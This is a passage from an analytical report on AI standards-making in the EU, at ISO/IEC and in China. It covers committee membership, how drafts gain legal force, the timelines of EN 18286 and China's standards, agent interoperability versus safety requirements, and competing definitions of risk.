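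MIIT/TC1, the industry ministry's own committee, is smaller and closer to business, with 41 members including company executives. Its secretary-general, Wei Kai, also holds a post in WG9, so he has to serve two authorities with different priorities.

### The case for industry experts

The European Commission defends industry's strong role on the grounds that companies have much of the detailed technical knowledge needed to turn a legal duty into a technical specification, and that they are the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's expert groups, companies that provide AI systems could not take part.

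A good argument against excluding companies from the committees is that somebody who has never run a large AI service may write a logging requirement that is impossible to meet, or one that leaves out what an investigator needs. The argument is even stronger for the most capable models, because few people outside the companies that build them have worked on them directly.

Corporate members don't all want the same thing. DEKRA, a testing and certification company, had two representatives in the 2025 count and may earn more from strict requirements than from weak ones. A small company that builds products on someone else's model may want the standard to require the model's supplier to hand over test results.

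Committees also face questions that technical knowledge alone can't settle. An engineer can explain how often an agent makes unauthorised payments and what it would cost to halve the number. That doesn't determine how many such payments the public should put up with, and the engineer's employer has a direct interest in the answer. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) accepts that leaving technical details to standards has advantages, but objects to private organisations making decisions about fundamental rights.

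Publishing affiliations would keep the expertise on the committees and still let other members judge whose interests an expert might represent. The Commission replied only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed. That is a weaker objection than its case against the conflict-of-interest rules, since publishing affiliations would not exclude any company from the committees.

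### Safety researchers and frontier developers

Nobody has published a count of AI safety researchers on these committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's categories don't separate them from other academics or campaigners, and JTC 21's own platform does not show employers. Some safety researchers may well sit on the committees as experts for a national body.

The organisations known to take part in JTC 21 mostly work on other aspects of safety. The European Commission names 5Rights (which campaigns for children online), the equality network Equinet, and Algorithm Audit as active participants. ETUC lists reports from OWASP, which works on software security, and from NoLeFa, a pilot project for a future EU facility that will test AI systems for the authorities. NoLeFa is the closest of these to a government safety institute, and its link with the committee could help drafters write requirements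 that authorities can test.

Among large developers of general-purpose models, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all had people in the JTC 21 sample, and the British mirror committee includes all three as well as Meta. The report on the sample mentions neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, but the sample missed at least 30% of the committee, so either could have had a seat.

China has gone further by putting Zhou Bowen, the head of a laboratory that builds advanced models, in charge of its safety group, WG9. At the group's first meeting, he called for work on frontier risks and suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Concordia AI, which works on the risks of advanced AI, has since joined the group.

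It is hard to tell what any of these participants have changed. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in JTC 21's drafts, but confidentiality makes it difficult to trace a clause back to the person who proposed it. The clearest documented change is to the definition of risk. The ISO/IEC version would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against opportunity and profit. According to the expert who sits on both committees, nobody in SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 had to write standards for a law. No comparable example exists yet for loss of control or dangerous capabilities.

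A safety researcher could have a significant effect on a standard because so few people draft it. If five people are drafting, a sixth who brings a finished test for dangerous capabilities has a good chance of getting it into the text. The researcher would need to join through a national body and attend meetings for several years, and a safety institute or foundation would have to pay for that time.

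## How a draft becomes a standard and gains legal force

A safety test that an expert proposes to an ISO/IEC working group usually has to go through several rounds of comments and two votes by national bodies before it appears in an International Standard. Even then, no developer has to run it, because ISO and IEC cannot make their texts binding. In Europe and China, a draft can become a legal duty more directly, because the authority that can give a standard legal force often orders or proposes it.

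### The international stages

SC 42, like every other ISO and IEC committee, follows Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. A full International Standard normally goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on starting the project | Two-thirds of those voting in favour, and five members that promise experts | 12 weeks |
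| Drafting | A working group writes the text | Agreement in the group | Often a year or more |
| Committee draft | Members comment | Consensus | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment on a complete draft | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | Same as at enquiry | 8 weeks |

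Abstentions do not count, and a draft fails if just over a quarter of the votes are against it. If 40 of SC 42's 49 participating members and eight other countries vote at the enquiry stage, the draft needs at least 27 votes in favour from the participating members, and 13 votes against from any of the 48 countries would defeat it. ISO (2026) gives a simpler version of the rule in its monthly update, saying that at least 75% of the members casting a vote must approve.

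The proposal stage may be the harder one for a new safety subject. A project on loss of control could get enough votes and still fail because only three countries had an expert to send.

Many of the new proposals that ISO listed in July 2026 carry the code SDT 36, which means a 36-month development track. The votes and comment periods in the table add up to less than a year, so most of the time goes into writing the text and settling disagreements, and shorter ballots would not speed things up much. The committee can already skip the final vote if members approve a draft at enquiry and it needs no technical changes. A Technical Specification needs only a two-thirds committee vote and no enquiry among all national members, but TS 8200 on controllability still took three years.

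### How an international text comes to bind

Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies against management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies check the auditors. A company that fails its audit can lose its certificate, which hurts its business if customers ask for one. But the auditors examine the company's processes, so a developer can pass without anyone outside the company testing its model.

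A contract can be stricter than the standard it refers to. A hospital could require its supplier to treat every "should" in a guidance document as if it were a "shall", and refuse to pay if the supplier didn't. This protects the hospital but does little for people who have no contract with the supplier, such as someone poisoned with the help of a misused model.

National standards bodies can adopt an International Standard as their own, change it or ignore it. The European Commission explains that agreements between European and international standards organisations allow European standards to refer to international ones or adopt them whole. Europe also drafts its own standards, which can move ahead of joint ones. In the newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith noted that the "home-grown" European standard on quality management had overtaken ISO/IEC 24970, a joint international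 and European draft on logging. The experts had reached consensus on the logging draft, but it was still waiting for its ballot.

Trade law can give an international standard influence even in a country that never adopted it. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate products must base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If another country complains about a rule that follows an international standard, the rule is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily unless shown otherwise.

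In 2002, the EU lost a case that Peru had brought against a regulation allowing only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as sardines. An international food standard let sellers call related species sardines too, if they added a word such as "Pacific". The EU had to change its rule even though the standard was voluntary.

If SC 42 published a weak standard for testing AI products, a country with a stricter test could face a similar complaint and would have to defend its test. The risk is smaller for general-purpose models than for robots or toys, because the agreement covers goods and most people use large models as online services. The WTO's agreement on services refers to international standards in much weaker terms. A government could also cite national security, one of the aims that justify departing from a standard, to defend tests related to biological weapons.

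### Europe: enquiry, vote and citation

The European procedure resembles the international one up to publication. National members have 12 weeks at the enquiry stage to vote and comment. CEN and CENELEC weight the votes by country size, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. Once a European Standard passes, all 34 members, including those that voted against it, have to adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

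This obligation also applies outside the EU. BSI, the British standards body, announced the quality management standard in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), although the AI Act is not law in Britain. A British company can buy and follow the standard, but doing so gives the company no special legal protection there.

Outside experts, whom artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* calls harmonised standards consultants, assess drafts against the Commission's request. Their opinion helps the committee find mistakes while it can still correct them, but the Commission makes the final decision. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews the published text and, if the result is positive, adopts a formal decision to cite the standard. Until then, the standard has no more legal force than an international standard. The Commission can exclude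 a weak clause from the citation. If a member country or the European Parliament objects later, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

Citation shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, but the presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission wrote in its request. EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. If a firm that sells a recruitment tool follows EN 18286, an authority has to presume that the firm's quality management meets Article 17. The authority can rebut that presumption with evidence, and it doesn't have to presume anything about the tool's accuracy.

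Firms may also ignore the standard and prove compliance in their own way, but this costs more and, for some products, rules out an easier procedure. A company that sells remote biometric identification may assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards for the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it has to use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. In 2026, the European Union kept a similar choice for AI inside regulated products, where the product law offers manufacturers a procedure based on harmonised standards.

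### Common specifications

If the committees fail to deliver, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, which the AI Act calls common specifications. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced on Springlex, lists reasons for using them, including delay, standards that do not comply with the Commission's request, and standards that do too little to protect fundamental rights.

A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but it is harder to depart from, because a provider that does not follow it has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission has to consult stakeholders and a committee of member countries, but it does not need consensus among industry experts or a vote by national standards bodies. Once a harmonised standard covers the same subject, the Commission repeals the overlapping parts of the specification.

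The standards for high-risk systems were more than a year late, so the condition of delay for adopting common specifications looked easy to meet. But under the Act, the Commission should also first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay, and that describes JTC 21's situation well. The Commission would have faced the same problems as the committee, such as how to measure robustness, with fewer people to solve them. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it listed common specifications among the things that were late.

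The Commission cannot yet use this fallback for general-purpose models. The Act allows common specifications on the duties of model developers only after the Commission has requested a standard on those duties, which it has not done. A request would therefore be useful even if JTC 21 was likely to refuse it or miss the deadline, because the Commission could then write the rules itself.

### Standards as part of EU law

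The EU's Court of Justice has ruled in three cases on the legal status of standards that a law relies on. The case with the greatest effect began when the floors and walls of a Dublin youth centre cracked. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed the rock under the floors, which contained a mineral that swells, and sued the rock's supplier, Irish Asphalt. The contract referred to an Irish version of a harmonised European standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the standard.

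In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could interpret the standard because it formed part of EU law. Private organisations had written the text, but the Commission had ordered and supervised the work, and the legal effects depended on citation in the Official Journal. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the rock was fit for sale under general contract law. For the same reason, an AI provider that follows EN 18286 could probably lose a civil case to a customer even while the authorities presume that it complies with the Act.

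In February 2022 the Court ruled on a Dutch complaint about cigarettes. An EU law required manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine by ISO methods that were not published in the Official Journal. The Court held that the methods bound manufacturers, who could obtain them through the standards bodies, but were not enforceable against the general public.

In March 2024, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, won a case against the Commission over access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission had refused access, mainly to protect the copyright of the standards bodies. The Court did not abolish the copyright, but it found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

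These rulings make AI standards more accountable after citation, because anybody can ask the Commission for the text and a court can interpret a disputed clause. They also give the Commission good reason to check carefully, and therefore slowly, before it makes a private text part of EU law. Unlike a faulty clause in an ordinary industrial standard, one in a cited standard can protect companies from the authorities until the Commission withdraws the citation.

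### China: binding on paper and binding in practice

The Chinese state controls the whole process of making a mandatory standard. Under the Standardization Law, a ministry or regulator proposes the standard, organises the drafting, collects comments and arranges the technical review. SAC, the standards administration, approves the project, numbers the standard and notifies foreign governments. The State Council, or an agency it has authorised, then issues the text. The law also requires the state to publish mandatory standards free of charge, which avoids the dispute over free access that Public.Resource.Org took to court in Europe.

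China's technical committees vote on drafts under rules that require three-quarters of the members to take part, two-thirds of those voting to approve and no more than a quarter to object. These figures are close to ISO's, but the voters come from Chinese companies, institutes and agencies instead of national standards bodies. A minority could in principle block a draft, as it could at ISO, but in practice it would have to oppose the regulator that proposed the standard.

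A recommended standard can become binding without changing rank if a law or contract refers to it. Companies in China must also disclose which standards they apply, and their products must then meet those standards. For generative AI, however, the regulator's approval matters more than either legal and contractual references or company disclosures.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company tests its service, writes up the results and submits them to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials can run their own tests and ask for changes, and the company cannot launch until they accept the filing.

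The reference text for these assessments is GB/T 45654, the recommended standard on the basic security of generative AI services, in force since November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary. A developer could try to prove by other means that its chatbot is secure, but it would have to convince the office that decides whether the chatbot can go online. A TC260 technical document, which ranked below a national standard, had the same role from early 2024.

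The CAC's plan for a security label on home cameras follows the same pattern. SESEC reports that TC260's secretariat issued a draft practice guide in March 2026 as the basis for testing cameras under the scheme, and that experts proposed a national standard built on the guide a few weeks later. Manufacturers could therefore prepare for the tests before the national standard existed.

The letters that mark a Chinese standard as mandatory or voluntary are therefore a poor guide to its force. A foreign developer that read only the mandatory standards would miss the text most likely to keep its chatbot off the market. The approach also gives the regulator a lot of discretion. Officials can start reading a clause more strictly without a vote, and a company that needs approval soon has little reason to dispute the change.

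### Two timelines

EN 18286 and China's planned standard on human-like AI services show how these procedures work in practice. Neither project deals specifically with the most capable models.

| Step | EN 18286 | Standard on human-like AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Authority starts the process | 22 May 2023, first request | December 2025, draft rules |
| Law or request changes | 23 June 2025, new request | 10 April 2026, final rules |
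| Committee members consider a text | Enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | WG9's first meeting, 31 March 2026 |
| Approval | Vote closed on 11 June 2026, adoption on 12 July | Expected in April 2027 |
| Standard gains legal effect | 14 October 2026 | After publication |
| Legal duties begin | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses | 15 July 2026 |

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21's drafts to go directly to publication if the enquiry vote was positive, according to ETUC. CEN-CENELEC added that in that case the committee would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. The decision left it unclear whether countries would vote on EN 18286 a second time.

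JTC 21 very probably did not use this shortcut for EN 18286. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. The scope of the approved version also has a new sentence, added after the enquiry, stating that the document is primarily for organisations that sell or put into service high-risk AI systems. The committee would have had little reason to revise the scope if it had left all comments for the next version. CEN and CENELEC's announcement of the standard does not mention a vote, so the catalogue entry is the best direct evidence.

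According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The iTeh entry still marks the standard as not harmonised, but it predates publication.

Drafting took most of the time. The enquiry began 29 months after the first request and lasted 12 weeks. The comments and formal vote took another 20 weeks, and the Commission cited the standard about three months after its adoption. Skipping the vote could have saved a few months from a total of almost 41.

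The Chinese standard is expected to be approved in April 2027, about 16 months after the draft rules. The comparison with Europe may make China look slightly faster than it is, because that date is only a forecast and mandatory standards usually give companies time to adapt before they take effect. But the CAC also had fewer people to convince, whereas the European text had to satisfy national committees, the Commission's reviewers and a new law.

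Both projects began before the legal text was final, so both had to be reworked. The CAC's draft rules would have required a human to take over the conversation in dangerous situations, for example when a user talks about suicide. According to AI Safety in China, the final rules call for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. A clause in the standard on how quickly a human must take over would therefore have lost much of its legal basis. The experts also disagreed on other points, including how users should be able to delete what a companion remembers about them and whether the two proposed levels of requirements, basic and enhanced, were too coarse.

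### Late standards and a later law

Under the AI Act's timetable, companies were to have standards to follow before the duties for high-risk systems began, but JTC 21 missed its deadlines. Smith reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, said standards and guidelines had to be in place before the Act started to apply. A company designing a recruitment tool, for example, would need to know well before the duties began what records it should keep.

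In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start once standards or other support were available, and by fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028. This removed an incentive to hold up the standards, because under the Commission's plan a company could have gained more time for the whole industry by raising objections in JTC 21.

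Late standards were only part of the reason for the delay. In the regulation that introduced it, the European Union also blamed the late appointment of national authorities and the lack of arrangements for outside assessment. These problems made each other worse, because a company without a standard needs more help from authorities and assessors, which were not ready either. The EU concluded that compliance would have cost much more than expected.

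The 16-month postponement for sensitive uses will have effects well beyond 2027, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after 2 December without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds more products that may stay outside the rules for years. AI products change often, which limits the problem, but the exemption may also give suppliers a reason to put off a major redesign.

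The standards may still come too late, even with fixed dates. JTC 21's logging standard is due at the end of May 2027. If the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took with EN 18286, companies will have about three months to use it before the duties begin. They will probably have less time to use the standards on accuracy and robustness. The Commission could publish guidance or common specifications to fill the gap, and the EU told it in the 2026 regulation to have support measures ready in due time.

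### Speed and its costs

The argument for speeding up is that without a standard, companies still have legal duties but must guess how to meet them, and authorities must judge each guess separately. Large providers can pay lawyers to work out what the duties require, while small ones may leave the market or hope that nobody checks. If lawmakers respond by postponing the duties again, the people the Act is meant to protect will wait longer for that protection.

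An imperfect first edition can still be useful. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a statement from the consumer organisation ANEC that EN 18286 turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. Rather than wait for a perfect text, a provider can start building those processes now and adjust them when the next edition appears.

The strongest argument against the shortcut of October 2025 is that it lets a committee publish a standard without a vote and before dealing with flaws raised in the comments. Suppose a hospital points out during the enquiry that one clause lets a provider skip an important test, and the committee leaves the comment for the next version. The Commission may notice the flaw and refuse to cite the clause. If it cites the clause, the authorities have to presume that providers who skip the test comply. Correcting the standard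 could then take years, and companies that had built their processes around the clause would probably oppose the change.

The final vote is a limited safeguard, because members can only accept or reject the text at that stage. It is useful mainly because the committee must first prepare a revised text and show it to everyone. It also gives ANEC, ETUC and the other organisations with special rights a last chance to submit an opinion. For EN 18286, these benefits were worth the 20 weeks between the enquiry and the end of the vote.

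The other main measure, a small drafting group for six delayed texts, was meant to speed up drafting, the stage that takes the longest. It may save more time than skipping a vote, and the working groups and the public can still comment on the drafts. But the boards asked for experts already active in JTC 21, who are disproportionately people whose employers pay for their time.

In China, the objections to speed are instead about the planned mandatory standard for agents, which some WG9 participants think comes too early. They have a point about the definition of an agent, which is still unsettled, since a vague one could cover every program that calls another program. Their objection is weaker when applied to the emergency shutdown that the draft would require. Companies already deploy agents that can spend money, and a requirement to be able to stop them does not depend on a mature theory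 of what they are.

A practice guide or Technical Specification would be a sensible first step in such cases, because it lets companies and laboratories try a test before failing it has legal consequences. TC260 has done this with home cameras. This is harder for AI in the European system, because the Commission needs harmonised standards by fixed legal dates, and a document without citation does little to meet that need.

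The rush to finish the standards requested by the Commission has also delayed work on newer subjects. According to ETUC, the technical boards stopped registering new proposals on 30 September 2025 unless they were directly linked to the Commission's request, although the boards accepted that some of the excluded proposals met a market need. The pause lasts until the enquiry on the requested standards ends, and a working group must finish dealing with the comments before it starts anything new. A proposal on testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities would have to wait behind the drafts on high-risk systems, unless the Commission requested it.

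## How interoperability and industrial goals compete with safety

A safety project shares experts and meeting time with the rest of a committee's programme, from vocabulary to chip interfaces. Counting the documents in each programme gives a rough idea of what the committees prioritise.

### What the committees work on

SC 42's documents are the easiest to count because ISO lists every title. In June 2026 the committee had 43 published and 49 in development. A month later JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) names only 22 of them. ETUC and iTeh Standards describe another 12, all of which JTC 21 adopted from ISO/IEC or is developing with it. For China, CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) and two SESEC reports from the same year give official numbers for 76 national documents.

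The table sorts these documents by the five jobs a standard can do. Each title counts once, under the job its wording suggests:

- Overviews, taxonomies and use cases count as terms.
- Architectures, interfaces and shared data formats count as compatibility.
- Tests, metrics and grading scales count as measurement.
- Documents about what an organisation does count as processes.
- Documents about what a system has to do or withstand count as product requirements, even if they only give guidance.

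Where a title is vague, the published description decides.

| Job | SC 42 (92 documents) | JTC 21 (34 of 53) | China (76 national documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix terms or describe the field | 28 (30%) | 8 (24%) | 2 (3%) |
| Make products work together | 9 (10%) | 0 | 19 (25%) |
| Define a measurement | 20 (22%) | 6 (18%) | 19 (25%) |
| Prescribe a management process | 29 (32%) | 15 (44%) | 8 (11%) |
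| Set a product requirement | 6 (7%) | 5 (15%) | 28 (37%) |

These figures are rough. About a fifth of the titles could go in another row. For example, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging counts as a product requirement, but it could also count as a compatibility standard because it contains a shared information model. The Chinese column leaves out all sector standards and relies on reports that highlight priorities. Two long series, on connecting agents and on grading devices, make up 16 of the column's 76 documents. Even without them, a fifth of the Chinese documents are about compatibility, twice the share in SC 42.

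In the last row, all six of SC 42's product documents protect people in some way. Four cover functional safety, one covers controllability and one covers logging. JTC 21's five also protect people, with two on logging and one each on transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. Only three of the 28 Chinese product documents are mainly about safety. They cover the security of generative AI services, the security of computing platforms, and trustworthy datasets. Most of the others describe what a model or platform should be able to do, for instance in a port, an office or a steel mill.

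Compatibility between products therefore competes seriously with safety in China, but hardly at all in the other two programmes. In SC 42, safety competes more with vocabulary and management, although many management standards deal with risk, so they are hard to separate from safety standards. About 28 of the 92 titles concern risk, ethics or a protective property such as robustness. Only four titles contain the word "safety", all of them on functional safety, and no title mentions agents.

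In Europe, safety content competes mainly with deadlines. According to ETUC, WG 2 set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks to finish its risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. A provider that uses the first edition may therefore have to identify more of the possible risks itself. At the meeting where members heard this timetable, the Commission blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise, so any project that took experts away from the requested standards would have made the delay worse.

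### China's growing list

By July 2025, China's AI committee (SAC/SC42) and the General Group that coordinates national work had identified 280 AI standards, of which 83 were national and 197 were sector standards. By December the total was 344, with 136 national and 208 sector standards. National standards made up 53 of the 64 additions.

Most of these standards had not yet been published. SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* (2025) lists 27 published national standards and 25 published sector standards for July, or 52 in all. With drafts and preliminary research included, its sector figures add up to the full 197, but its national figures add up to only 50 of the 83. SESEC's report on the plenary that week describes all 83 as published, which is probably a mistake. The totals are a better guide to China's ambitions than to the rules companies already have to follow.

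China's ambitions for AI standards are mainly industrial. In its 2024 guidelines, MIIT set three targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies taking part in promoting and applying standards, and a Chinese role in at least 20 international standards. None of these targets measures safety, and China could meet all three without finishing a single safety standard. The four guiding principles are innovation, application, collaboration within industry and openness. MIIT does tell standards bodies to coordinate development with security, and it makes safety and governance one of the seven branches of the standards system.

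As of July 2025, CESI's list of safety and governance work contained 21 national standards, of which three had been published and 11 were only proposals. One is a maturity model for companies adopting AI, which SESEC describes as a tool for industrial transformation. CESI argues in the same report that the world's attention has moved from regulating safety to innovation and development.

SAC/SC42 continued in this direction in the second half of 2025, when it added to its priorities the maturity model and a nine-part series that grades the intelligence of phones, televisions, glasses, earphones and other devices. CESI officials said that consumers could not judge such products without a common scale. Helping consumers compare products is reasonable, but if a phone earned a higher grade by completing more tasks without help, its maker would have a reason to remove the step where the phone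 asks the user for permission.

Work on robot standards gives a clearer sign of which topics come first. SAC/SC42 planned an evaluation system based on five standards, covering trustworthiness, levels of intelligence, large models, data quality and data collection. In December 2025, four of these were official projects, but the one on trustworthiness was still awaiting approval.

The count above includes only a few documents from TC260, the cybersecurity committee, which has its own programme, so the count doesn't show that officials are indifferent to safety. The industrial committees may expect TC260 to handle the dangers. This arrangement works as long as safety requirements can be added to a finished product, which is doubtful for AI agents.

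### Two sets of standards for agents

SAC/SC42 is drafting a seven-part series on how agents identify, find and call one another. CESI presents it as a domestic answer to two American protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and A2A lets agents from different makers work together. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation to develop as an open standard. CESI wants China to go from following to leading in agents and to keep its industry "safe and controllable", which here largely means not depending on foreign technology.

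TC260's WG9 is working on a mandatory security standard for agent applications, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. The table compares the titles in the series with the main provisions SESEC lists for the mandatory standard.

| Subject | SAC/SC42's series on connecting agents | WG9's mandatory security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design | Part 1: general architecture | Security from design to maintenance |
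| Identity | Part 2: identity codes; Part 3: identity management | Identification of agents |
| Finding other agents | Part 4: descriptions; Part 5: discovery | No separate provision |
| Exchanging messages | Part 6: interactions | Protection of inputs and outputs |
| Using tools | Part 7: calling tools | Calling tools and using system permissions |
| Personal and other data | No separate part | Collection and use of data |
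| Human control | No separate part | Human intervention in high-risk operations; emergency shutdown |
| Records | No separate part | Log retention and live monitoring |

The two projects overlap on identity and tools, so each could help or hinder the other there. Human control and records appear only in WG9's list. The other project's parts on architecture or interactions could still include an approval step, but their titles give developers little reason to expect one.

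The definition of an agent is disputed, and critics of the mandatory standard also argue that the technology is immature and that early binding rules could hold back innovation. The standard would cover applications on a phone, computer or server that can call tools to carry out a user's wishes. WG9 could answer some of the criticism by applying the strictest duties to particular actions, such as payments, instead of to everything called an agent.

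The objections about definitions and immature technology apply equally to the connection series. A committee that can't define an agent will also struggle to decide which programs need an identity code. SESEC reports no similar dispute over that series, probably because its guidance is voluntary. However, experts told the December meeting that the documents might become recommended or even mandatory standards after trials.

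### If the connections settle first

Suppose a traveller's agent finds a hotel's agent, which asks a third company's agent to take the payment. WG9's standard requires a person to intervene in high-risk operations, and the traveller approves a €200 booking. If the message format has no place for proof of that approval, the payment agent cannot check whether the traveller approved the booking or for how much.

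The committees could add the missing field later, but companies would not all update their agents on the same day. In the meantime, a payment agent would have to either reject messages in the old format and lose customers, or accept those messages without proof. Companies would probably request a long transition, or a rule that only the traveller's own agent has to ask for approval. Email had a similar problem because its original protocol did not verify who had sent a message. Decades of additions have reduced forgery but not ended it.

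Emergency shutdown raises the same difficulty. The traveller's agent may stop when told to, but the hotel's agent already has its instructions and belongs to someone else. Unless every agent in the chain recognises and passes on a common message cancelling the task, each company can meet the shutdown requirement for its own product while the booking goes ahead.

Compatibility can also conflict with data protection. A hotel agent may work better if it receives the traveller's whole conversation, including a remark about a medical condition. TC260's data security group has proposed that agents pass on only the minimum context and use lists of approved contacts. An interaction standard that made it easy to send everything to any agent would discourage both practices.

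Mandatory safety standards would eventually prevail, because they take priority over guidance. The connection series is also easier to revise than most technical standards, since it must go through trials before it can gain a higher rank. Settling the connections first would therefore probably lead to a few years of weaker protection and some less strict requirements. That is less serious than a permanent gap, but still serious when agents already handle money.

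SAC/SC42 could avoid much of that cost by reserving space in its formats for approvals, spending limits and cancellations before WG9 decides how companies must use them. TC260 has also recognised the wider problem. According to AI Safety in China, the committee's report on agents proposes standards for the security of connections and of cooperation between agents, but these are much less developed than the guidance on connecting agents.

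### When compatibility helps safety

Identity codes and logs are useful for safety as well as for trade. If the €200 booking turns into a €2,000 charge, an investigator has to find out which of three companies' agents changed the amount. With a common identity system and log format, the investigator can put the three records in order and see where the amount changed. Without them, each company's log may make sense only to its own engineers.

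A shared identity also lets people act on the result. If one agent keeps overcharging people, its operator or a payment network can block that agent everywhere instead of warning each hotel separately. SAC/SC42's experts similarly considered a unique product code necessary for tracing humanoid robots and using them safely, although they still had to discuss whether such a scheme was practical.

SC 42 has two projects of this kind. ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June 2026, sets out common logging capabilities and a model for organising the logged information. ISO/IEC 25870 will define the data elements for reporting AI incidents. If ten companies used these elements to report the same fault, a regulator could see that the reports matched.

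An identity code shows only who an agent is, so an agent that an attacker has taken over still carries a valid code. Logs are also limited, because an investigator can use only what the agent or its operator recorded. A common protocol gives every product that uses it the same weaknesses, so a flaw in how agents find one another could expose thousands of products at once. These problems are a reason for security experts to help write compatibility standards, but they don't justify doing without such standards.

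### One text for several markets

Compatibility can also mean that countries use the same standards. At a summit in Seoul in December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU promised AI standards that would support regulatory alignment and foster interoperability, trust and inclusion, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). A company that can follow one set of standards in every market saves money, and a small country gets standards it could not have written alone.

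Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN can develop a standard together, with one of them leading the work and the members of both voting in parallel. The Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC does the same for electrical standards. CESI describes the Vienna Agreement as a way of turning European standards into international ones, but Europe also adopts international standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* describes finding and adopting them as part of JTC 21's work.

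The EU requires an international standard to fit the AI Act before it can support the law. JTC 21 has often responded by keeping two documents on one subject. In November 2025 it put ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, to its members for adoption without changes, even though it was already writing EN 18286 for the Act. A company can therefore use ISO/IEC 42001 to reassure customers around the world and EN 18286 to satisfy European authorities. Some paperwork will serve both purposes, but the company still has to check two sets of requirements.

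### Two definitions of risk

International standards and the EU's AI Act conflict most sharply over the meaning of "risk". ISO's general standard on risk management defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and ISO/IEC 23894 applies that approach to AI. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose a refund agent would save a company €1 million a year but has a 2% chance of delaying refunds to 10,000 customers with foreign names, which would cost the company €200,000. If the objective is profit, the expected loss is €4,000, which is tiny next to the savings. Under the Act's definition, the company has to consider a 2% chance of discrimination against 10,000 people, and the savings don't reduce that risk.

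A company that made treating customers fairly one of its objectives could reach the same decision under either definition. But the company chooses its objectives, and if it leaves fair treatment out, an auditor who checks only whether it managed the risks to those objectives may have no reason to object. The ISO definition also counts good surprises as risk, which makes sense for an investment plan but is strange in a discussion of injuries.

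The international bodies' own documents also differ on how to define risk. Guide 51, the ISO and IEC guide to writing about safety in standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm, much as the EU AI Act does. Functional safety engineers use the same idea. The Act follows the tradition of product safety, while SC 42's risk management standard follows that of organisational management. SC 42 could have chosen Guide 51's definition for AI, and could still adopt it in a future edition.

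JTC 21 is writing its own standard on risk management, but Europe also has ISO/IEC 23894 in its catalogue as guidance. Two people in the same company could both say they had "reduced the risk" of the refund agent, one by buying insurance against lawsuits and the other by fixing the delays.

### How China uses international texts

China also borrows from international standards but departs from them when they touch on risk. SAC/SC42 has adopted two key international texts, one on terminology and one on management systems. Its policy is to prioritise international standards that suit China and to turn more Chinese standards into international ones.

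GB/T 46347, the committee's standard on managing AI risk, follows the process in ISO/IEC 23894 but grades and calculates risk in its own way. SESEC stresses that the Chinese standard is neither an adoption nor a modified version of the international one. A foreign company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 will recognise the steps, but it can't use its existing assessment to show which level it reaches under the Chinese standard.

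China's planned national standard on generative AI risks will depart further from its international counterpart, ISO/IEC TS 25568, even though China leads the work on both. The members who wanted the Chinese standard published first hoped for an early regulatory framework and a first-mover advantage in shaping how the domestic industry develops. In June 2026, the international text was still a committee draft.

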